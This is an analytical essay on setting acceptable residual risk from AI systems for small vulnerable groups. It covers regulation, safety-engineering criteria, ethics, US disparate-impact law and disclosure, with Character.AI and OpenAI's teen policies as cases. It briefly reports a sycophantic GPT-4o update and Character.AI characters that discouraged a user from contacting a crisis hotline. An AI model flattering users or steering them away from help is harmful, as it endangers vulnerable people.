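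NIST's framework explicitly leaves risk tolerance to organisations, their sectors, and any laws or norms that apply. It does call for development to stop while severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Below that level, a company could set a very high tolerance, document it, and still follow the framework.

Like a company following NIST's guidance, a European provider chooses its own figure for acceptable risk. But the European provider has a legal duty to reach a defensible judgement and keep records of it, and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. NIST's guidance is voluntary, and there is no penalty for departing from it.

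### Four acceptance criteria

Neither the Act nor the draft standard gives a figure for acceptable residual risk, so a provider needs an *acceptance criterion*, a rule for deciding when the risk is low enough. Four such criteria are common in safety engineering, and applying them to one hypothetical product shows how they differ.

A chatbot advises a million people on their medicines. Of these, 20,000 have severe kidney disease, and a dose that is safe for others can kill them. Without the chatbot, everyone would rely on a printed leaflet. The company can have a pharmacist check every answer to the kidney patients, and can add a check by a second pharmacist.

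| | Deaths a year among kidney patients | Deaths a year among others | A kidney patient's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet only | 3 | 20 | 1 in 6,667 |
| Chatbot alone | 4 | 6 | 1 in 5,000 |
| With one check | 1 | 6 | 1 in 20,000 |
| With two checks | 0.5 | 6 | 1 in 40,000 |

**A fixed limit** rules out any risk above a certain level. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published the best-known limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers. For members of the public who have the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000. It regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable for both groups.

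The chatbot alone would exceed the public limit, because a kidney patient's risk is 1 in 5,000. Averaged over all users, the risk is 1 in 100,000, well within the limit. But HSE's figures are for *individual* risk, which it assesses for hypothetical people in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as the person most exposed. Applying the limit to the average user would therefore be a misuse of it.

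The limits also need care because HSE devised them for workplaces and industrial sites, which expose a limited number of people. A chatbot with a billion users could keep each user's annual risk of death at 1 in a million and still cause 1,000 deaths a year, which few people would call broadly acceptable. A product of that size needs a limit on total harm as well as on each person's risk.

Proving compliance is also hard. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patient-years without a death. The 20,000 kidney patients would take a year and a half to accumulate that many, and the company would have to learn of every death.

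**"As low as reasonably practicable"**, or ALARP, applies between HSE's two limits. A company must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the benefit is worth. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 English case about a mine. In a rough formula, the company must adopt a measure unless:

cost of the measure / value of the harm it prevents > disproportion factor

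The law doesn't set a factor, but in evidence to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, HSE suggested about 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Under these factors, the company has to spend proportionately more to protect people at greater risk.

With one check, the kidney patients' risk is within the public limit but fairly close to it. Suppose the second check costs £5 million a year and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. The check prevents half a death a year, worth £1 million, so its cost is 5 times its benefit. For a risk this near the limit, that cost is probably not grossly disproportionate, and the company would have to add the check. If the check cost £20 million a year, the ratio would be 20 and the company could refuse.

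Under **comparison with an existing alternative**, a system is acceptable if it is at least as safe as what people would otherwise use. French railway engineers have long applied a rule of this kind to new systems. Over all users, the chatbot alone is safer than the leaflet, with 10 deaths a year against 23, but for kidney patients it is more dangerous, with 4 against 3. The criterion would therefore protect kidney patients only if the company made the comparison for them separately. With the first check added, the chatbot is safer than the leaflet for both groups.

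The result depends on the alternative, which can vary within a group. A patient with a good specialist might be safer without the chatbot, while one who can't get an appointment might be safer with it. A poor alternative also sets the standard too low. Police could defend a biased face search by showing that witnesses pick out the wrong person even more often.

Chatbot developers commonly compare a new model with the one it replaces, which allows risk to increase gradually. If each of five releases is 10% riskier than the last, and no test is large enough to detect the change, the fifth is 61% riskier than the original. A developer can prevent this by also comparing every release with one fixed baseline.

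**Cost–benefit analysis** requires a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. American lawyers know a version of it from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand held that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose the first pharmacist's check costs £12 million a year and prevents three deaths, worth £6 million at the same value as before. It fails this test. The fixed limit would have required the company to add that check or an equally effective one, or to stop serving kidney patients.

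The result also depends on how many people are affected, even when each person's risk is the same. If 200,000 kidney patients faced the same individual risk, and the check still cost £12 million because most of its cost was fixed, it would prevent deaths valued at £60 million and pass easily. ALARP is also sensitive to group size, although a larger disproportion factor reduces the effect.

A full analysis also counts lost usefulness. Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that traffic moving at 5 km per hour would kill fewer people, but the public would lose most of the value of driving. In the example, checking answers might delay them by a day and send half the kidney patients back to the leaflet. There would be 0.5 deaths a year among those who stayed and 1.5 among those who left, so the check would prevent two deaths a year instead of three. By the same reasoning, a company should not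 release a product if the risk remains high after every feasible measure and the benefit is slight.

A company can combine these criteria, as HSE does by setting an upper limit and applying ALARP below it. That combination seems the best starting point when a small group of a product's users is at high risk, because the limit protects each member regardless of the group's size. All four criteria require an estimate of harm, so none of them can justify accepting a risk when the assessor has abstained, as Srivastava recommends when evidence is missing.

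### Limited, justified and modifiable

Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on factors that numbers don't measure, such as who agreed to it. Van Lier and colleagues propose three conditions that cover more of these factors. They had learning robots in mind, but the conditions apply to other systems too.

Residual risk must first be limited. Whether it is limited depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. Frequent failures may be tolerable if they are easy to repair, but small harms can accumulate. For example, a single speech recognition error is a nuisance, but daily errors can make a person give up on the service.

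The risk must also be *justified* publicly. It isn't enough that people put up with it, since they may use a product only because they lack information or a realistic alternative. The assessor must ask who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. Finally, the judgement must remain *modifiable*. Playground equipment that was safe when a council installed it can burn children in a hotter climate, so an earlier approval shouldn't bind anyone.

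The face search on the UK's Police National Database, with its much higher false-match rate for Black women, makes a good test.

Without figures on how often officers catch the errors, it is unclear whether that risk was limited. Most missed errors probably lead to questioning at worst, but some could lead to an arrest.

The justification is weaker still. Police chiefs accepted the risk on behalf of Black women, who could not refuse the search and would seldom know it had happened. The police could defend the lower threshold because it produced more leads, but they kept even the threshold secret. To make that argument properly, they would have had to explain the choice in public and show how many of the leads were correct.

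The police could easily modify the decision, as they showed by raising the threshold and then lowering it again. But the data protection regulator learned of the bias too late to object at the time. The search therefore fails on justification, regardless of what an audit of the officers' checks might show.

The same system might well have met a fixed limit on wrongful arrests, as forces had reported none. The three conditions identify the problem because they take account of power and secrecy. However, they give no quantities, and van Lier and colleagues don't say who has to find a public justification convincing, so two careful assessors could apply them and disagree. They work best as a second check on a risk that has already met a numerical criterion.

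### Rules that reach chatbots

Most general-purpose chatbots fall outside Article 9 of the AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk only if it is, or is part of, certain regulated products, or if its provider intends it for a listed use such as hiring, credit, education or policing. General conversation and companionship are not listed, so having suicidal users does not make ChatGPT a high-risk system.

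That changes when someone uses a general-purpose model for a listed purpose. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a hypothetical recruitment system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The system's builder has to comply with Article 9 but depends on the model's developer for much of the evidence. If the developer won't explain how it trained and tested the model, the builder may be unable to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. An employer who repurposes an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants can also become a provider under the Act, with the same duties.

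The Act prohibits using any AI system, including a chatbot, to exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A companion chatbot designed to make lonely teenagers spend money might well break this rule. The rule is less likely to apply to a chatbot that merely fails to notice that a user is in crisis.

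The most capable general-purpose models have their own rules, and developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter commits to deciding, before going ahead, whether each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. As in Article 9, the developer sets the criteria. But the commitment covers only systemic risks, meaning those that stem from a model's advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market or society at scale. Every signatory must assess four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bad advice to people with eating disorders would count only if the developer identified it as a systemic risk to public health, and harm to a small group may never appear large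 enough to qualify.

The code does address who makes the decision. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must define and allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Separating these roles would also help with harms to small groups, because a team whose job is to release a model has reasons to trust a favourable average.

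In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 imposes duties on search services and on services where users can encounter one another's content. As passed, it covers chatbots that let users share characters or conversations, or that search many websites, but not every private conversation with a chatbot. In early 2026 the government announced it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

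A covered service that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them, considering different age groups separately, and take proportionate steps to manage those risks. This requirement is more specific about groups than Article 9. A company can't meet it by assessing only the average risk across all users, or even across all children. But the word "proportionate" again leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

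New York and California have taken a more prescriptive approach. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. In California, operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and must take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. People who suffer an injury because an operator breaks the law can sue.

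Such rules are easier to enforce than a duty to reach acceptable risk, because a court can check whether a protocol exists. But an operator can have the protocol and still miss half the crises. The extra protections for minors also depend on the operator knowing who is a minor. These laws set minimum safeguards and leave the operator to judge the remaining risk.

### When to reopen the decision

An acceptance decision rests on a particular product, group of users and body of evidence, and all of these change. Article 9 requires regular review and the use of data from live operation. The UK Act goes further on timing, since a covered service must carry out a new risk assessment *before* it makes a significant change to its design or operation. Several kinds of event should reopen a decision:

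- The developer changes the model, its instructions or a safeguard. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update took only days to alter the risk to people with delusions.
- A new group starts using the system, or an old group uses it for something new. A homework chatbot that adds friendly characters may become a companion.
- A test shows that a safeguard works less well than the assessment assumed, as when parents received no alert after explicit disclosures.
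- A serious incident occurs, or reports of one kind of harm cluster in one group.
- A better safeguard or a safer alternative becomes affordable. Under ALARP, a measure that was grossly disproportionate last year may be compulsory this year.

The company should choose the numerical triggers for reopening its decision in advance, for the same reason that it does so with test thresholds. In the medicine example with two checks, it expects half a death a year among kidney patients. If it reopens the decision after two deaths in a year, it has a 9% chance of a false alarm each year. If the risk has returned to four deaths a year, it has a 91% chance of noticing within the year.

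That trigger is met only after people die, and it would take decades to reveal a 50% rise. Counting less serious events gives an earlier warning. If one wrong dose in 200 is fatal, half a death a year corresponds to 100 wrong doses a year, and a rise to 150 would be noticeable within a year.

The company also has to decide what to do with the system during the review. Restoring the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is a good default when that version was safer for the affected group. Otherwise the company can restrict the feature for that group until the review is finished. With an expiry date, someone has to justify the risk again or withdraw the system even if no trigger fires.

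## Weighing harm to a small group against benefit to others

An acceptance criterion is hardest to apply when a change that protects one group would disadvantage other users. In the invented example of a chatbot with a million weekly users, 60 of the 80 hazardous events that get past the safeguards each week occur among 20,000 vulnerable people. If the developer sets a limit of 0.1% a week, the chatbot passes on its average rate of 0.008% but fails on the group's rate of 0.3%. To bring the group within the limit, the developer would have to cut its weekly events from 60 to 20. Whether it should do so depends on what would be lost as a result and who would lose it.

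### Three rules, three answers

Suppose the developer can make only one of three changes, and every event does the same amount of harm. A better general filter would prevent nearly all the remaining events outside the group but none inside it. A detector trained on the group's messages would prevent 15 of the group's 60 events. A strict mode that ends any conversation that looks risky would prevent 40 of the 60, but it would also cut off other users who needed an answer, and some of those users would come to harm.

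| | Events in the group | Events elsewhere | Total | Group's rate | Total, counting the group's events double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.3% | 140 |
| General filter | 60 | 2 | 62 | 0.3% | 122 |
| Group detector | 45 | 20 | 65 | 0.225% | 110 |
| Strict mode for everyone | 20 | 80 | 100 | 0.1% | 120 |

A developer that minimises total harm would choose the general filter. A developer that caps every group's rate at 0.1% would have to choose the strict mode. A developer that gives extra weight to the worst-off group by counting each event in it twice would choose the group detector.

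In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-Taking* (1953), the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for minimising total harm. If you had to choose between the options without knowing which user you were, with an equal chance of being any of them, your weekly risk would be 62 in a million with the general filter and 100 in a million with the strict mode, so you would choose the filter. This rule also treats an injury as equally bad whoever suffers it.

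Adding up harms and benefits runs into trouble when small losses to many people outweigh a grave loss to one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in a television transmitter room, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If the viewers' disappointment is added up, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there, but Scanlon thinks no audience is large enough. A chatbot developer that put a value on every second of delay could likewise justify switching off a check for users in crisis because it slows replies for enough other people.

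Ignoring the number of people affected isn't much better. John Taurek argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) that someone who could save either one stranger or five might fairly toss a coin, but few people would accept that rule for an ambulance service. A more moderate position is to add up harms only when they are similarly serious. This would exclude the seconds of delay but still count the 80 events that the strict mode allows outside the group.

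Scanlon's own theory gives a reason to cap the rate. He holds that nobody could reasonably reject a valid principle, and he compares people's objections one at a time. Compared with making no change, the strict mode lowers a group member's weekly risk by 0.2 percentage points and raises any other user's by about 0.006 points. The member therefore has about 33 times as much at stake as any single other user, and on this view the weaker objections of 980,000 people can't be added together to outweigh the member's.

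Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) explains why it matters that the group is identifiable. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless officials vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Frick thinks officials may choose the riskier vaccine, because it is a good gamble for every child. But if they know it will fail in 1,000 particular children because of their genes, he thinks it would be wrong to use it, although the number of deaths is about the same.

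The group's members face the higher risk whether or not anyone has measured it. The distinction still seems to favor a company that never breaks down its results by group, since it could call the risk a gamble that all its users share. But if the company could have found the higher risk with a reasonable test, not knowing about it is a poor excuse.

A cap can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose the best available safeguards would still leave the group with 30 harmful events a week, a rate of 0.15%, which exceeds the cap. The developer could then comply only by excluding the group. If the chatbot also persuades 100 members a week to get help that averts equally serious harm, excluding the group would prevent 30 harms a week but allow 100 others.

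The developer could apply the cap to harm minus benefit instead, but the 30 and the 100 may be different people, and a person the chatbot injures gains nothing when it rescues someone else. Companies can also claim benefits more easily than they can measure them. It seems reasonable to let a service exceed the cap only if the group itself benefits more than it is harmed, no feasible safeguard would do better, and the evidence of benefit is as good as the evidence of harm.

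Giving extra weight to the worst-off avoids the sharp cut-off of a cap. Derek Parfit set out this idea in *Equality or Priority?* (1995), arguing that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. On this view, reducing the group's rate from 0.3% to 0.225% is progress, even though both rates are above the cap. Harm to other users still counts.

The weight is hard to choose. In the example, the general filter is the best option if the weight is below 1.2, the group detector if it is between 1.2 and 2.4, and the strict mode if it is above 2.4. No experiment could show that 2 is right and 3 is wrong. Very large weights lead to *maximin*, the rule of making the worst-off position as good as possible. Under that rule, reducing events in the group from 20 to 19 would justify raising events elsewhere from 80 to 900, because other users' rate would still be slightly lower than the group's.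 John Rawls defends a principle of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for individual decisions like this one.

The rules disagree here partly because the options are crude. Suppose the developer could turn on the strict mode only for users it identifies as group members, and that it identifies 90% of members but also includes 5% of everyone else. About 24 events would then occur in the group and 23 elsewhere. That beats every option in the table on both the total and the weighted total, but at 0.12% it narrowly misses the cap. Looking for a better-targeted safeguard will often be more productive than arguing about the weight. Where a choice remains, a cap on severe harm, with the exception for services that benefit the group, protects small groups most reliably. A weight chosen in advance can then decide between the options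 that meet the cap.

### When the group's circumstances matter

The same rate of harm can be easier to justify when the people harmed also get the benefit. A speaker of a minority dialect who uses a dictation app puts up with its errors in return for faster writing. If an employer uses the same speech recogniser to score job interviews, the employer saves time while the applicant bears the errors. Benefits to the employer can't compensate the applicant, so they should count for less than benefits that the applicant shares.

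Consent can help justify a risk if the person understands the risk and has a real alternative. A user may read that fewer than one user in ten thousand encounters a hazardous event each week. If she belongs to the group, her own risk is one in 333 a week, or about 14% over a year if the weeks are independent, so she has not agreed to the risk she actually faces. A teenager usually needs a parent to consent as well, and a person with a developing delusion may be unable to judge the risk they face.

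People can avoid a risk only if they know about it and are able to leave. Scanlon discusses a city that has to move hazardous waste. Officials fence off the site and warn residents, yet someone goes in out of curiosity. He thinks the officials may have done enough, because they gave people a good opportunity to avoid the harm. A warning gives much less protection to someone who has come to depend on a chatbot.

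*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers. One user described a panic attack on waking to find the site down. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. Saying that users like these can always stop using the product is a weak defence of it.

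When an AI system makes decisions about people, their ability to avoid its errors depends on which systems other organizations in the market use. If ten employers use independent programs that each wrongly reject an applicant 20% of the time, the chance that all ten do so is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same program and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%. An error rate that is tolerable at one company can therefore shut someone out of a line of work when every employer uses the same program.

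Existing disadvantage matters for two reasons. A further loss usually hurts more when someone already has little money, poor health or few people to turn to, which is Parfit's reason for giving extra weight. A system can also turn an old injustice into a new one, as the hospital algorithm did by using low past spending on Black patients as a sign of good health. The first reason applies to anyone who is badly off, whatever the cause. It does little to protect a group that is at high risk from a product but otherwise prosperous, so the developer still needs a cap for that group.

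### Disparate impact in US law

American discrimination law weighs a group's loss against an organisation's purpose. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The Supreme Court held that they were unlawful unless related to job performance, even if the employer had not meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on employment discrimination.

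Employment disparate impact cases have had three steps, as summarised in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). The applicant first shows that a specific practice causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

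Suppose a program that scores CVs selects 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 80 of 400 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, a ratio of 0.67. US federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance with this many applicants. The employer responds that the scores predict job performance. The applicants' expert then finds another version of the program that predicts performance equally well and selects 280 white and 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.89. If the employer refused to switch to that version, it would probably lose a discrimination lawsuit.

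Looking for an alternative works particularly well with software. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) points out that developers can usually build many models for the same task that are about equally accurate but affect groups differently. A developer that looks for them before release may find one that narrows the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy.

Disparate-impact law compares outcomes between groups. It does not require an organisation to minimise total harm or to keep any group's rate of harm below a limit. A large disparity can be lawful if the practice is necessary and nobody finds a better one, and a program that wrongly rejects 60% of every group shows no disparity. The search for a better practice resembles the test of reasonable practicability, since both depend on what else the organisation could have done. The law also applies only to certain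 characteristics and decisions, so it would not cover most harm that a chatbot does to users in distress.

The Trump administration has set out to end federal enforcement of this doctrine. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the employment guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger, the office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related, require only a rational business purpose, and accept an alternative only if it serves that purpose equally well. In the CV example, the employer would no longer have to prove that the scores predict performance well.

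Other agencies have withdrawn their own rules or stopped bringing such cases:

| Agency | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Department | Announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its regulation | Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) |
| Education Department | Rescinded its rule in July 2026 | ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) |
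| Federal Trade Commission | Stopped pursuing such cases in August 2026 | Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact* |
| Health department | Ended the standard in a 2026 final rule | KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) |
| EEOC | Sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines | Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* |

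Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, such as schools and hospitals. Private citizens have not been able to sue under its disparate-impact regulations since 2001, so an agency that rescinds one of these regulations removes the main federal route for such complaints. But in employment, disparate impact is part of the statute itself, so workers can still sue, and courts do not have to follow the Justice Department's opinion. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed a suit over Workday's applicant-screening software to proceed as a collective action for people over 40.

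The administration's main argument is that a rule based on outcomes pushes organisations to make decisions by race. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave this reason and also said that such cases exceed its authority. The concern has some basis, because an employer that fears a bad ratio might adjust its hiring to avoid one. But an employer that compares several models before using any, and then applies one to every applicant, need not treat anyone differently because of race.

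In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC, defends the older approach. Burrows argues that the law is right to judge any screening tool by whether it measures what the job requires. AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. This is a strong argument against a test based on intent. A face search or a hospital algorithm can fail one group without anyone intending harm, so a law that covers only intentional harm will miss most of the residual risk in such systems.

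### Two decisions about teenagers

Character.AI and OpenAI responded differently to similar worries about minors. Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited them to two hours a day, with further cuts to follow, and promised a new age-checking system. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters. The change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

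Character.AI said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The concern is harm from intended behaviour, which a better filter would not remove. According to Futurism's *Scratch That*, its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told The New York Times that chatbots were not the right entertainment for teenagers. The article criticises the company's announcement for mentioning neither the lawsuits against Character.AI nor any internal safety research.

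The company also had reason to doubt its content controls. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts how Futurism tested the platform after a Florida mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son. Futurism found many characters built around suicide, including one that discouraged a tester from contacting a crisis hotline.

Child-safety advocates praised the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how the company would verify ages. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, says its age restrictions are easy to evade with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still get in. Researchers writing in The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) argue that the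 ban removed too much because it also stopped creative and playful uses.

OpenAI kept its service open to teenagers, with teen protections and parental controls. In July 2026 it argued that barring them from AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared to use a technology that will define their time, and compared such a ban to asking an earlier generation to stay off the internet until 18. It also extended its alerts to tell parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for violating its rules on violence. The think tank researcher Alex Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, also opposes blanket bans and favours parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

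The internet comparison is a good argument for giving teenagers some access to AI, but not for giving them every feature. A teenager can learn to use AI for schoolwork without having a chatbot as a confidant. OpenAI also gains future customers by keeping teenagers as users, and a promise to protect them means little without effective safeguards. In reply, critics mainly cite the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, in which hotlines and alerts were missing.

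The difference between the two products partly reconciles the two decisions. Character.AI sold conversation with characters as entertainment, so it withdrew only the feature it considered hazardous, whereas a ban on ChatGPT would also take away homework help. Under a cap with an exception for services that benefit the group, OpenAI has the better case for access if it can show that the benefit to teenagers outweighs the harm to them and that no safer version would benefit them as much. It has not published the figures needed to show this.

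Most evidence about what happened after Character.AI's ban on users under 18 comes from teenagers' own accounts. One wrote on Reddit that they had cried for days, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Another used the app for comfort when friends and a therapist were unavailable, and a 13-year-old said she was losing her memories with the bots (WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships*). Namvarpour and colleagues collected posts about age restrictions on several platforms. Some users in those posts accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing emotional support, and one had relied on an app to manage their mental health.

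This grief is hard to interpret. It shows that some teenagers lost something they valued, but strong distress at losing a chatbot is also a sign of the dependence that worried regulators. People who post about a loss are unlikely to be typical, and some of these posters may not be teenagers.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether the ban reduced harm. A fall in incidents on Character.AI would not show that it did, because teenagers may have moved to other chatbots. If the ban prevented 100 serious harms on the platform, but 40% of the teenagers moved to a chatbot with twice the risk, 80 would occur there instead. Researchers could learn more by comparing sleep, loneliness and use of other chatbots between 17-year-old users, who lost access, and 18-year-olds, who kept it.

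There may be little time left for such a study. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and will close the platform if it finds no suitable buyer, according to *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026) raises the question of what will happen to millions of private conversations, which are also the best record of what the ban changed. The bankruptcy is poor evidence about the cost of protecting minors. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company's court filings attribute it partly to legal costs but also describe a business that was unsustainable without them.

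### Parents and experts judge the same conversations

Both companies decided for teenagers and their families what risk was acceptable. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 26 Americans outside the companies, eight of them parents and 18 people with a background in developmental psychology, whom they call experts. Eleven people aged 13 to 21 had donated 253 of their Character.AI chat logs. The researchers chose eight excerpts from these logs. After five pilot interviews, they had each participant read four excerpts and explain what seemed beneficial, what seemed risky and what should happen next.

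Parents often called a conversation high-risk after a single mention of suicide or a single flirtatious message, while experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. One parent wanted to be texted immediately if her child wrote anything suicidal. One expert would have the chatbot suggest a hotline after a passing mention and alert parents only if the mentions continued. Another thought that any mention of suicide should be reported, as it would be in counselling.

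Parents and experts also disagreed about values. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs and bullying, while experts feared that teenagers would stop confiding in a system that reported on them. Experts might welcome a reply that affirmed a teenager's same-sex attraction, but some conservative parents would regard that reply as harmful. Some parents and experts did agree about romantic role-play. Twelve participants, including members of both groups, thought it could be acceptable for minors under some conditions, while six thought it never was.

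How the event is defined can decide whether a product passes, so whoever defines it makes much of the decision before anyone chooses a limit. Suppose that each week a chatbot gives a poor answer to 40 of 20,000 teenagers who mention self-harm, and that 10 of the 40 have mentioned it repeatedly. If every mention counts, as it does for the parents, the rate is 0.2% and the chatbot fails a cap of 0.1%. If only repeated mentions count, the rate is 0.05% and it passes.

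Yu and colleagues propose "negotiated safety", in which families adjust a system's safeguards to their own values while respecting the teenager's autonomy. This seems right where reasonable families differ, such as on whether a 15-year-old may role-play a first date. But it is a poor way to set limits on severe harm, because the teenager bears the risk if a parent chooses weak safeguards or never opens the settings. A parent can also be part of the danger, as some of the experts recognised when they warned against directly contradicting parents on gender and sexuality.

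The sample was small and self-selected, and the experts' qualifications ranged from a relevant degree to work experience, so the study can't show how common each view is. It also left out teenagers' judgements, though teenagers had supplied the conversations. They know what they would stop telling a chatbot if it alerted their parents, and a criterion set without that knowledge could make them less safe. For severe harm, a regulator would be better placed than a company or a single family to set a minimum that no setting can lower. It should hear from clinicians, parents and teenagers first. Families could then choose stricter settings, and crisis help would always be available to the teenager.

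## Disclosing the risk that remains

Families can choose stricter settings only if they know what the default ones miss. An employer choosing a hiring program and a regulator checking a company's claims need the same kind of information, and the developer usually has most of it.

### Who needs to know what

Parents deciding whether a child may use a product, and what to watch for, need a few plain sentences about the harm, who faces it and where the protection stops. Knowing that ChatGPT's alerts work only on linked accounts, and can take hours to become available, would help them more than a test score. An adult in a crisis will probably not read a disclosure, so the information has to reach that person or a relative beforehand.

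A deployer needs a separate rate for each group, because its mix of users may differ from the provider's test sample. Suppose a speech recogniser fails on 1% of calls from native speakers and 6% of calls from everyone else. If native speakers made 90% of the test calls, the provider's average is 1.5%. A clinic where native speakers make only 40% of the calls should expect 4%, which it can calculate only from the separate rates.

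Regulators compare companies, so they need common definitions and denominators. They also need access to the records behind each figure. Researchers need enough detail to repeat or correct an estimate, including the raw counts and the detector's recall and specificity.

### What a usable disclosure contains

A disclosure that people can act on contains:

- the group
- the harm, defined closely enough that two people would count the same cases
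- the rate, with its denominator and an interval
- the safeguards that the rate assumes
- what the developer did not test.

Take the invented chatbot with a million weekly users, and suppose that its vulnerable group consists of teenagers. The developer might write:

> Last week about 60 of our 20,000 users aged 13 to 17 (0.3%, 95% interval 0.23% to 0.39%) received a reply that encouraged disordered eating. Among other users the rate was about 0.002%. The figures for teenagers cover those we recognised as such, with our stricter mode switched on. We have not measured the rate for teenagers who gave a false age, or in languages other than English.

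The last two sentences matter as much as the numbers because a parent can learn from them which children the figures exclude. The same developer's claim that its safeguards stop 93% of hazardous events doesn't specify a group or include a rate per user. Where the developer has no estimate, it should write "unknown", as it would in its risk register.

### Instructions to deployers

Article 13 of the EU AI Act entitles deployers of high-risk systems to some information about the remaining risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires providers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The instructions must also give, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific groups on which the provider intends it to be used.

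The British police face search shows why the figures for groups matter, although EU law does not apply to it. A force that knew only the overall false-match rate would not know to treat a match to a Black woman with particular caution.

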